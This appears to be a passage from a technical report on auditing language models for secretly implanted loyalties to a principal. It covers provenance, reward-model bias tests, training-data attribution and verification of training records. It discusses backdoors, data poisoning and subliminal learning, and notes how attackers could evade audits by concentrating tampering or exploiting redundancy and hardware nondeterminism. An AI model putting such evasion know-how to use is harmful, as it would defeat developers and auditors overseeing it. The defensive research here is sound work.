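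Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting any of these attacks in the data. Since then, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Hu and colleagues have recovered a teacher's hidden trait from the data it produced, by searching for a prompt that would explain that data. The paper's own method identifies such traits from the changes in the student's weights, without using the data. It is not yet known whether either method would find a loyalty that depends on a condition.

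### What a record of sources adds

A record of how someone produced a list of numbers might reveal favouritism towards Donald Trump that a reader could not detect in the numbers themselves. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's system prompt explicitly told it to love the target, so an auditor who knew which model wrote the data, and with what instructions, would see the favouritism. If somebody had instead trained the trait into the teacher's weights, the auditor could still test the teacher, where the favouritism may be stronger than in the student.

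For this reason Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each synthetic example. They recommend checking text written by the model under training especially carefully, since subliminal learning requires a shared base model. The results of Draganov and colleagues suggest that developers should keep equally careful records for text from unrelated models.

Draganov and colleagues also found that their attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, which was not true of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A large poisoned share should be easier to trace, because the attacker's contributions would make up much of a complete record of sources. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with audits of the whole dataset and of the finished model.

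Provenance also helps auditors find ordinary poisoned documents. Once a screen turns up one, the auditor can retrieve the other documents from the same website, supplier, account or week, which is much easier than finding each poisoned document by its content. If 200 of the 250 poisoned documents came from one supplier that provided 2,000 in total, an auditor who searched that supplier's documents would find that one in ten was poisoned.

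Documents from a respectable source can still be poisoned, though. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training corpus. An attacker can also spread poisoned documents over many sites. Source checks work best for data that a known company, employee or model produced, because the auditor can then question the company or employee, or test the model.

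### How a biased scorer spreads favouritism

Favouritism can also enter during reward-based training even if no document in the data is slanted. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers that flatter the principal, each round of training moves the model a little further towards such answers. An auditor who reads the training logs sees ordinary answers with plausible scores.

A small bias in the scores can have a large effect. Developers usually reward the model for its score and penalise it for drifting away from the model they started with. Let P₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y to a question, r(y) the score and β the strength of the penalty. The probability of y that best balances the two aims is proportional to

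P₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

If the reward model adds a bonus b to every answer that favours the principal, the odds of a favourable answer over an otherwise equal one rise by a factor of exp(b/β). With b at 0.12 and β at 0.1, the factor is about 3.3, so a model that favoured the principal in half its answers before training would do so in 77% afterwards. With β at 0.05, the share would be 92%. Training may stop before the odds rise this far, and the shift would then be smaller.

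The model may also learn something broader than the bias itself. The model in Anthropic's auditing game also exploited errors that its trainers hadn't taught it to exploit. That experiment didn't involve favouritism, but a model that learns from its scores to praise a politician's speeches could similarly start to excuse his conduct.

### Testing a reward model with matched pairs

Auditors can test a reward model more directly than a chatbot, because it accepts any answer they give it and returns a number. They don't have to persuade it to produce the slanted answer first. A paired test works as follows:

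1. The auditor writes a question and an answer that is favourable to the suspected principal, such as a positive assessment of how a politician handled a flood.
2. The auditor makes a copy in which a comparable politician's name replaces the principal's throughout.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and the auditor subtracts the second score from the first.
4. The auditor repeats this with many different questions and averages the differences.

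To judge whether the average difference could be due to chance, the auditor divides it by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Suppose 200 pairs give an average difference of 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is then 0.6/√200, or about 0.042, which gives z ≈ 2.8. If the reward model scored the two names equally on average, a difference this large in either direction would occur about once in 200 tests. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 0.04 to 0.20.

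This is good evidence if the auditor suspected one person from the start. But if the auditor tests 25 possible principals, there is roughly an 11% chance that at least one will reach 2.8 by luck. Raising the threshold to about 3.1 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, but the auditor would then need almost 390 pairs per principal for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.12. As in tests of a finished model, the pairs should come from separate questions, not from variations on a few.

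The choice of answers matters too. A reward model may prefer any answer that contains a famous name, including a critical one, and this would look like favouritism if the auditor tested only praise. A better design uses four versions: praise and criticism of the principal, and praise and criticism of somebody comparable. The auditor then calculates

(praise of A − criticism of A) − (praise of B − criticism of B),

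where A is the principal, B is the other person and each term is a score. A positive average means that the reward model favours praise over criticism more strongly for A than for B. Using several people as B guards against the possibility that the reward model merely dislikes one of them. The answers should also be equally true of both people, since a reward model ought to mark down praise for something that never happened.

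A bias that survives these checks shows that the reward model favours A, but not that anyone put the bias there. Most reward models start out as language models and may have learned the bias from favourable press coverage of A. The auditor can repeat the test on a checkpoint from before the reward model was trained on human ratings. If the bias appears only after that training, the ratings are the first thing to check.

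### Looking for tampering in the ratings

Raters usually see two answers and choose the better one. Under the standard statistical model for such choices, a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0.12 gives a probability of 53%. A reward model can therefore acquire the bias in the example if raters choose the favourable answer 53% of the time when they should have no preference.

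Such a slant is hard to detect in the ratings. The auditor would need about 2,200 relevant comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing 53% from 50%, whereas the paired test has about the same chance with 200 pairs. Real rating data also probably contains few comparisons in which the two answers differ only in how they treat the principal.

The auditor can do much better with a record of who gave each rating. A 53% average could come from 6% of raters always choosing the answer that favours the principal and the rest being neutral. A neutral rater would choose that answer 20 times out of 20 only about once in a million, so an auditor who checked 1,000 raters separately could be fairly confident that anyone with such a record didn't get it by chance. Coordinated raters could hide by favouring the principal less consistently, but they would then need more people for the same effect.

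Two studies cited by Souly and colleagues show that attacks through ratings are possible. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human preference data used to train a reward model so that a trigger phrase would make the final chatbot comply with harmful requests. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark by Tingchen Fu and colleagues, tests many backdoor attacks on preference training and finds them feasible. According to Souly and colleagues, none of this earlier work examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. It is therefore unclear whether an attacker would need a fixed number of bad ratings, as with documents, or a fixed share.

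PoisonBench includes direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. An auditor can still run the paired test, because the method implies a score for every answer. Apart from a term that depends only on the question, the score is β · log(P₁(y)/P₀(y)), where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of answer y after and before this stage of training. The auditor needs both checkpoints to calculate this. The question-only term doesn't cancel when the auditor swaps the name in the question, but it does cancel in the four-version design if the praise and criticism of each person answer the same question.

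### Why a clean reward model does not clear the final model

Even if nobody has tampered with the reward model, someone may have implanted a loyalty through pretraining or example conversations. The reward model can correct this only if it scores an answer that reveals the loyalty. If the activation condition occurs in one prompt in a million and reward-based training uses 100,000 prompts, there is about a 90% chance that the condition never comes up and the model never loses reward for its loyalty. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived reinforcement learning that did not specifically target them.

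A reward model can also have its own activation condition, as in the attack by Rando and Tramèr. Pairs of ordinary answers would then show no difference in score, and the auditor would again have to search for an unknown condition. Even without a deliberate backdoor, the auditor's test answers may not resemble those the reward model scores during training, because training pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score, including odd phrasings that no auditor would think of writing. The auditor can reduce this problem by taking test answers from the training logs, especially from late in training, and swapping the names in them.

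The choice of questions can also introduce a slant. For example, the training questions about one politician might mostly concern his achievements, while those about his rival mostly concern scandals. Even a fair reward model would then give high scores to accurate praise of one and accurate criticism of the other, and the model being trained might learn to treat them differently in general. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the questions as well as the scores. Many developers also combine several reward models with scoring code, and each needs its own check.

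A biased reward model doesn't prove that the final model is biased. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may have been strong, the relevant questions may have been rare, or later training may have reversed the effect. But the auditor can use the paired test to choose which principal and subjects to ask the final model about. If the final model favours the same principal, the auditor can run the same questions on the checkpoint saved just before reward-based training. If that checkpoint is even-handed, the model almost certainly acquired its favouritism during reward-based training or a later stage.

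## Tracing a behaviour back to the training examples behind it

Training-data attribution starts from something the model does, such as preferring one politician to another, and estimates how much particular training examples contributed to it. It can therefore link favouritism in the finished model to a batch of data, whereas screening the data for suspicious documents only shows that the data looks bad.

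### The ideal experiment

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to train the model again without it and compare the two models. Researchers call the difference the leave-one-out effect. To measure it, the auditor has to express the favouritism as a number. One suitable choice is

f = log P(answer favouring A) − log P(matched answer favouring B),

where A is the suspected principal, B is a comparable person and P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. The question might be which of two candidates has the better plan for flood defences. f is zero if the model finds both answers equally likely, and positive if it leans towards A. As in the paired test of a reward model, the auditor writes both answers and only reads off the numbers.

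Nobody could run this experiment for every example. Lamerton and Roger used a file of about 60,000 conversations, so testing each one would mean fine-tuning about 60,000 models, and a pretraining corpus has many millions of documents.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. They come from statistical work of the 1970s, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain the reasoning. If example z counted for slightly less in training, the trained weights would shift a little, and that shift would change f. For removing z altogether, the estimate is

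change in f ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

- n is the number of training examples and θ is the list of trained weights.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on z, which measures how badly the model predicts z. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly.
- ∇f is the corresponding gradient of f. The raised T means that the formula multiplies the lists together entry by entry and adds up the results.
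- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the loss curves sharply, the other examples hold the weights in place and removing z hardly moves them.

Some papers give the effect of adding weight to z instead of removing it, which reverses the sign.

Take a model with one weight and 1,000 training examples. The gradient of f is 2, the gradient of the loss on z is −3 and the curvature is 4. The estimate is

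(1/1,000) · 2 · (1/4) · (−3) = −0.0015.

The loss on z falls as the weight increases, so training on z pushed the weight up. Without z, the weight settles 3/(4 · 1,000) = 0.00075 lower. Each unit of weight adds 2 to f, so f falls by 0.0015, and the odds of the answer favouring A fall by about 0.15%. The example therefore contributed slightly to the favouritism.

### Why the effects of 200 examples may not add up

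If 200 examples each have this effect, their effects add up to a fall of 0.3, which would cut the odds by about 26%. That sum can be wrong even in a model with one weight. Assume that each example's loss is a parabola with a curvature of 4. The gradients of the 200 examples sum to −600, and those of the other 800 balance them with +600. Without the 200, the total curvature is 3,200, so the weight moves by 600/3,200 = 0.1875 and f falls by 0.375 rather than 0.3.

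The error grows if the 200 examples supplied most of the curvature. If each supplied 12 of the 4,000 total, the other examples would supply only 1,600, and f would fall by 0.75. Something like this could happen if the poisoned documents were almost the only ones that mentioned the principal.

Redundancy can make the scores misleading in a different way. If an attacker plants 500 poisoned documents where 250 would be enough, removing any one leaves 499, which is still enough. Each document therefore has a leave-one-out effect near zero, even though together they are the entire cause. The ideal experiment would fail here too, because it removes only one document at a time.

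Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found redundancy of this kind in a 7-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed how often it did so. Training on a random 5% was enough to produce the full effect.

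The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, with positive curvature in every direction. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, neural networks usually violate these assumptions, and the standard corrections move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

Even that effect is hard to measure, because training a model twice with different random numbers gives slightly different results. Suppose f varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.0015, the auditor would need to train about 17,000 models with z and as many without it. A fall of 0.3 would show up after a few runs of each kind. Retraining can therefore check a suspicious group of examples, but not an individual example.

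### The main families of methods

A language model's Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so it is too large to invert directly. EK-FAC, a common approximation, works layer by layer. *TiKMiX* (2025) credits Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic with using it in 2023 to apply influence functions to models with 50 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues noticed that the influence scores depended more on surface features of the text than on its meaning.

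Gradient-similarity methods leave out the Hessian and compare ∇f with ∇L(z). An example scores highly if a training step on it would move the weights in a direction that raises f. Some of these methods, such as TracIn, sum the comparison over several checkpoints. Other methods compare the model's internal activations on the training example with those on the query (the question and answer under investigation).

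Text matching compares wording and doesn't use the model. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in an open model's training data that match the model's output word for word. A match shows only that the model could have learned something from the passage.

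Poison forensics starts from an incident, such as a harmful answer that a user received, and works back to the data that caused it. Shawn Shan and colleagues' *Poison Forensics* (2022) is an early example, and *UTrace* (2024) takes up the problem for models that several parties train together. An investigator can proceed by elimination:

1. Split the training data into groups of similar examples.
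2. Estimate whether the model would still have given the harmful answer without each group.
3. Discard the groups that make no difference, and split the rest again.

Testing whole groups of training examples handles redundancy better than scoring examples one at a time. But if the poisoned examples are spread over several groups, each group may appear harmless because the others are enough to cause the answer.

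### How accurate the rankings are

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential examples are related to the behaviour being traced. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with every sentence that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact and once with as many of those sentences removed as they could identify. They took test items that only the model trained on the full data got right and ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. This difference is the same kind of contrast as f.

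For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences shared that pattern. For pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did, while BM25, a keyword-search method, retrieved matching sentences perfectly. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. For models trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one half. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked highly partly because the method scales every gradient to the same length and so gives short texts more weight.

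Most of the other sentences ranked highly for grammar were still relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". An auditor should therefore expect a list that mixes direct causes, indirect support and examples that rank highly by accident. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased text and tracing facts, and found that no method was best at all three.

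Studies of misbehaviour have found similar results. Paulo and colleagues scored training examples by their influence on the models' answers to 44 questions, counting more harmful and less harmful answers in opposite directions. They then removed examples according to their scores and retrained, with 12 runs for each setting. Removing the highest-scoring 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 45% to 40%, while removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. The scores clearly measured something real, but removing the most influential fifth of the data left most of the misbehaviour in place.

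Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, traced backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They started from a prompt that had already triggered the backdoor and ranked the fine-tuning examples to find the ones responsible. A ranking scores 1 if it places every poisoned example above all the clean ones, and a random ranking scores close to the share of examples that are poisoned. Six existing gradient methods and a variant of one scored 0.04 to 0.11. Their own method, which compares internal activations and how training would change them, scored 1.0.

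We can infer little about secret loyalties from that result, because the auditor already had an example of the backdoor in action, which is the hardest thing to get. If a fixed phrase sets off the backdoor, an ordinary text search for that phrase would also find the poisoned examples, and Li and colleagues didn't include such a search in the comparison.

### When the evidence is spread over many documents

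Most ways of implanting a loyalty need many examples, which makes attribution harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and measured what share of the right documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

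TRAK, a gradient method, found about 90% of the relevant documents when each invented fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC, another gradient method, fell from 70% to 45%. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents worded like the query, TRAK found almost none of the relevant ones. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, did well throughout because each invented fact contained distinctive words. The training examples behind a real loyalty might not contain such words.

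They traced much of the problem to two features of the usual calculation. It averages over all the words in a document, although only a few may carry the evidence. It also gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the next word a probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) · gradient of the negative log-odds,

where the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the usual loss shrinks the gradient to a hundredth. A model that has learned its poison thoroughly could therefore leave the poisoned examples with very low scores.

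Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. The share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On another set of facts, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered the model's accuracy by 40% with log-odds, compared with 8% before. These changes might help trace a loyalty that shows in a few words, such as a name followed by a recommendation. They would probably help less if the favouritism lay in the tone of a whole answer.

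### Data that looks harmless

A training example's gradient depends on how the example would change the model, so it can sometimes reveal a problem that a person reading the example would miss. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure pieces of code with the gradients of the models' harmful answers on other subjects. The insecure code's gradients were more similar to those of the harmful answers, and this similarity separated insecure from secure code with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

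At 0.604, an insecure example outranks a secure one only about 60% of the time, which is too weak to show that any single example is insecure. The ranking may still help an auditor who knows where the data came from to identify a suspicious source. If one supplier's examples outranked another's 60.4% of the time, comparing 100 examples from each would show a difference that chance alone would produce about once in 90 such comparisons.

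Attribution might in principle also help with subliminal learning, where text matching would find nothing in the lists of numbers. None of these tracing experiments tested that or involved a model with an implanted loyalty.

### What it costs

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives 6pD as the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute gradients for a whole training set, where p is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training the model on that data takes about as many operations, so attribution over an entire pretraining corpus requires roughly as much computation as a second training run.

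Methods that reduce the computation needed are improving. *STRIDE* (2026) reports results for pretraining data at a scale where some rival methods were too slow to finish. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on the same fine-tuning examples. The fastest, Vector Filter, measures how far each example's activations point in the direction that represents a trait. Checking results by retraining can take more computation than producing them, as it did in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

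| Work | Task | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Compressed gradients for 939,343 fine-tuning examples, using only the model's last four blocks | About an hour on eight H100 chips |
| Kowal and colleagues | 1,000 examples with influence functions, not counting the inverse Hessian | 1,161 seconds |
| Kowal and colleagues | The same examples with Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| *STRIDE* | A model with 1.38 billion parameters, trained on 18.2 billion tokens | 9.9 hours |
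| Sindlinger and colleagues | Reproducing all the reported experiments, including training | About 730 GPU-hours |
| Yu and colleagues | The main comparison of attribution methods | About 2,400 GPU-hours |
| *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* | Checking attributions by retraining | About 5,700 GPU-hours |

At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, processing a million examples would take 13 days with influence functions and 16 hours with Vector Filter. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the training data was about a different subject from the misbehaviour. In one case, the data was faulty solutions to school mathematics problems and the misbehaviour was a general tendency to give "evil" answers.

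An auditor of a large model would normally narrow the data first, for example to documents that name the principal. In the earlier example of 10 million documents, that would cut the cost by about 99%. The auditor could also save money by computing the scores on a smaller model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* argues that data influences small and large models in consistent ways. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that scores carried over only partly between models and worked best on the model that produced them, so an auditor with access to the suspect model should use that one.

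### Querying by suspected principal

Every method that ranks data by its effect on a behaviour needs that behaviour as a query, so an auditor who hasn't found the activation condition has no known behaviour to use. Banerjee and Aarne list finding the data behind even a known backdoor as an open problem.

The auditor can still choose a suspected principal and calculate f for ordinary questions about that person. This works if the loyalty also slightly affects ordinary answers. If the model is even-handed until the condition appears, f mostly reflects press coverage and other innocent sources, which will fill the top of the ranking.

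The arithmetic of gradient similarity shows why the missing condition matters. Yu and colleagues explain that, in a typical layer, each word's contribution to the gradient is the product of two lists of numbers, the layer's input (a) and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output (d). Without a Hessian, the similarity between a word in the query and a word in a training example is therefore

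(a_query · a_example) × (d_query · d_example).

The left-hand bracket compares the contexts as the model represents them, and the right-hand bracket compares the changes that training would make. If the poisoned examples all feature users with extreme political views and the query doesn't, the changes may still match well because both favour the same politician. But if the similarity of the contexts drops from 0.8 to 0.1, the score drops to an eighth of its previous value.

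Guessing conditions takes much less computation here than in a behavioural audit, because the auditor can compute the gradients of the training data once and reuse them for every query. Reddy and colleagues store only 64 numbers per layer for each example. With 25 principals and 100 possible conditions, the auditor would compute gradients for 2,500 queries and then make only simple comparisons. The ranking may also reveal the condition. If many of the top examples for one politician are conversations with extremists, the auditor can add an extremist user to the query and run it again, then test the finished model with similar prompts.

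The choice of B matters too. Lamerton and Roger trained one of their 7-billion-parameter models only on examples of the loyalty, without contrasting examples to teach it when the loyalty should not apply. That model also acted on behalf of politicians who resembled the principal. If the auditor chose one of these politicians as B, much of the favouritism would cancel out of f. The auditor should therefore use several people as B, including some who have little in common with A.

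A query can target an idea instead of a particular answer. Kowal and colleagues replaced f with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". In one example, a user asked about revenge, and the model's violent reply also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions linked the reply to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while the new method linked it to data about crime and historical oppression. An auditor could try a direction that represents favouring A over B, but Kowal and colleagues tested only evil and sycophancy, and a direction built from ordinary prompts might miss a dormant loyalty.

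Some methods don't need a particular behaviour to trace. *GradSentry* (2026) flags fine-tuning examples whose gradients spread over unusually many directions, because the gradients of poisoned examples tended to do so. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses saved checkpoints to estimate how much examples influenced pretraining in general. An auditor could use either method to shortlist examples, but would still have to work out whom they favour.

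Querying by principal is worth trying when the data and weights are available, because each extra query takes little computation. But a ranking full of ordinary news articles is only weak evidence that a model has no loyalty to that person.

### What the training record has to contain

To calculate a gradient correctly, the auditor needs each example exactly as the model received it, after all filtering and formatting, and needs to know which parts counted towards the loss. Paulo and colleagues, for example, trained their models only on the assistant's replies, so an auditor who counted the users' messages too would get the wrong gradients. For reward-based training, the auditor needs all of the model's scored answers.

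The weights matter too, including checkpoints from around when the model saw the suspicious data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full history might record the weights, gradients, random seeds and batch of data at every training step, but expect this to take too much storage. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one copy of the weights at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes, so saving the weights at each of 100,000 steps would take 1.4 petabytes. A developer could instead keep occasional checkpoints and the order of the data, and an investigator could then rerun the training between checkpoints. The rerun may not match the original exactly, because training usually isn't deterministic.

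Attribution also produces a ranking even when the training record is missing the documents that caused the behaviour, and documents that did not cause it will then rank highest.

### Why high influence does not prove intent

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead to unwarranted blame, so the auditor needs a matched control before accusing anyone. One control is to run the same analysis for several other politicians and see whether A's top documents score unusually highly or come from unusually few sources. A stronger one is to retrain the model several times without the suspicious group of documents, and several times without random groups of the same size. If the favouritism disappears only when one supplier's documents are missing, they very probably caused it. If it remains, those documents may still have contributed, because others could be enough to sustain it.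 This much retraining is practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining.

Showing that the documents caused the favouritism doesn't show that anyone intended it. Suppose two developers train identical models on the same flattering article about a politician. The first developer collected the article from a newspaper's website, while an employee at the second secretly added it to make the model favour the politician. The article has the same gradient and the same influence score in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor has to find out who added the article, when, and whether they tried to hide it.

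## Proving that the training record is complete and belongs to the model

Screening training data and tracing a behaviour to its source both assume that the auditor has the true training record. If a developer hands over a clean dataset, a fair reward model and tidy logs, but an employee also trained the model on a file missing from that record, the auditor could examine everything correctly and still approve a model with implanted favouritism. The same could happen if the record were accurate but the company deployed a different model from the one it describes.

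*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, describes how a developer could train a model on a private dataset, then on the trust's data, and claim to have used only the trust's data. The declared documents would all be genuine, and the model would have trained on them.

### From raw data to the served model

The auditor has to connect each stage of the model's history to the next one:

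| Stage | What could go wrong | How the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Someone adds documents or gives them a false source | Compare the files with hashes made at collection, and a sample with the original sources |
| Transformations | Someone swaps a filter or edits the data without logging it | Rerun the logged filters and compare the results |
| Batches | The training program reads other documents, or reads them in another order | Work out the order again from the recorded random seed |
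| Checkpoints | Someone does extra training or edits the weights | Repeat the training between two checkpoints |
| Final weights | Someone replaces the file | Compare its hash with that of the last checkpoint |
| Served model | Someone loads other weights or changes the system prompt | Check hashes on the machines that answer users |

Together, these checks can establish that the record of the training run is complete. Suppose the auditor knows the starting weights, can reproduce every checkpoint from the one before it using only the recorded data and code, and confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in use. Then there is no gap in which anyone could have done unrecorded training. In practice, auditors don't have the computing power to reproduce every checkpoint, and rerunning the training on ordinary hardware doesn't reproduce them exactly.

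The starting weights need their own check. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) requires a run to start either from random weights or from an earlier model with its own verified record. If the developer says the weights were random, a statistical test compares them with the distribution the developer claims to have drawn them from. One small image classifier failed this test after an average of seven training steps, and a larger one failed after a single step. A model that had been secretly trained beforehand would therefore be very unlikely to pass as untrained.

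### Hashes, signatures and logs

Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same cryptographic hash. A developer who gives an outsider the hash of a dataset before training therefore can't quietly remove 250 documents from it afterwards. The developer can also build a Merkle tree by hashing each document separately, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove that a document belongs to a dataset of 10 million, the developer then needs to reveal only that document and 24 hashes.

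A digital signature on a hash shows who approved the file. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep signed records of every checkpoint, with its data sources, settings and test results. They also recommend write-once storage, copies of the data in several places, and regular re-hashing to check that the files haven't changed. Changes to a dataset and the release of a model should both need approval from several people. A log is harder to edit if each entry includes the hash of the previous one, because deleting an entry then breaks the chain.

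Transformation logs, which list the filters and alterations applied to the data, are easier to verify than training because most filters give the same output each time. An auditor can run the logged steps on the original files and check that the hash of the result matches that of the dataset used in training. Filters that rely on a language model's judgement may be less repeatable, so the developer should also keep the individual judgements.

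These measures protect a record after someone has written it, but they don't ensure that it's true. A document whose source is recorded falsely still gets a valid hash, and an employee who trains a model outside the logged system leaves no entry in the log. Requiring several approvals forces an attacker to recruit or deceive more people, but reviewers who approve a file of 60,000 conversations have probably read only a few.

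Banerjee and Aarne also point out that hashes are much less useful during training. The weights change at every step, so there is no approved version to compare them with. The auditor has to repeat some of the training to find out what the weights should have been.

### Why repeated training gives different weights

Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves the total at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most large models, split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that varies with the hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a program can give identical results every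 time on one machine and different results on another.

Each difference is tiny, but training has thousands of steps, and each builds on the result of the one before. Jia and colleagues measured the effect by retraining a small image classifier from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. When they repeated a single step, the new weights were almost identical to the old ones. When they repeated the entire run, the new weights were about 95% as far from the old ones as those of an independently trained model. A software setting meant to make results repeatable lowered this to 57%, but it didn't help with a larger classifier.

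An auditor can therefore repeat only short stretches of training, and has to accept small differences between the recorded weights and those the repeat produces. An attacker can hide a small change within that tolerance.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues turned this kind of repetition into a protocol:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights, along with the settings and a list of the examples used since the last save. The developer also records hashes of those examples.
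2. The developer encrypts and signs this record, and can publish it with a timestamp to show that nobody wrote it later.
3. The auditor picks the segments in which the weights changed most, loads the saved weights from the start of each one and repeats the training.
4. The auditor accepts a segment if the resulting weights are close enough to the ones the developer saved.

Jia and colleagues designed the protocol for a different purpose, which was to let developers prove that they had trained a model, for example when someone else claims to own it. They argue that faking a record should take at least as much work as training. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers found ways to make false records with little work, and nobody has yet shown that the method is practical for the largest models.

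Even if false records were as expensive as real ones, the expense would not deter a state or executive who could pay for a second training run. Checking the largest weight changes isn't well suited to finding loyalties either, since a few hundred poisoned examples might not produce an unusually large change.

### Checking the claimed data against the checkpoints

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to catch developers who are willing to spend more than the original training cost. They first remove most of the developer's freedom to choose random numbers. The developer hashes every training document, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number of its choice and hashes the result. This gives the seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the documents.

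Changing a single character in the dataset changes the whole order, so a developer who has trained on one dataset can't easily find a cleaner one that fits the same checkpoints. The measure should also make it harder to tamper with the random numbers alone, which is how the narrower backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues works. The developer can still try different 32-bit numbers, but that gives only about 4.3 billion possible seeds per dataset.

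The auditor then tests whether the model trained on the claimed documents when the developer says it did. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d.

M is how much lower the model's loss is on a given document than its average loss on unseen text. If the loss averages 3.20 on unseen text and 3.15 on the document, M is 0.05. Choi and colleagues found that M jumps just after a model trains on a document and then gradually falls. The auditor calculates M for 1% of the documents at several checkpoints. If the jumps don't appear where they should according to the record, the developer may have skipped some of the data or invented the checkpoints.

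This test can't reveal training on undisclosed documents, because the auditor has no copy of them to test, but repeating the training can. In one experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, Choi and colleagues added 5% undisclosed computer code to one segment of 1,000 training steps. When they repeated that segment with only the declared data, the resulting weights were noticeably different from the original ones.

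A backdoor may need far less data than that. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of one of these GPT-2 segments. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, other small additions of data or small changes to the weights.

### Replaying a random sample

If a run has 10,000 segments and the auditor replays 300 at random, the chance of including one particular segment is 3%. If 100 segments are altered, the chance of including at least one is about 95%:

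| Altered segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 replays include at least one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 100 | 95% | about 294 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 29 |

Replaying randomly chosen training segments is therefore good at exposing a record that is false in many places, but poor at finding a single altered segment, which can be enough to change the final model. The segments after it all replay correctly because they build on the altered weights.

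An attacker would want to concentrate the tampering. If someone scattered 250 undisclosed documents at random over the run, they would affect about 247 segments, and 300 replays would almost certainly include one of them. Packing the documents into one segment would reduce that chance to 3%, provided they still worked. Even in the scattered case, the auditor would have to recognise the effect of a single extra document, which may be impossible if the check allows for hardware differences.

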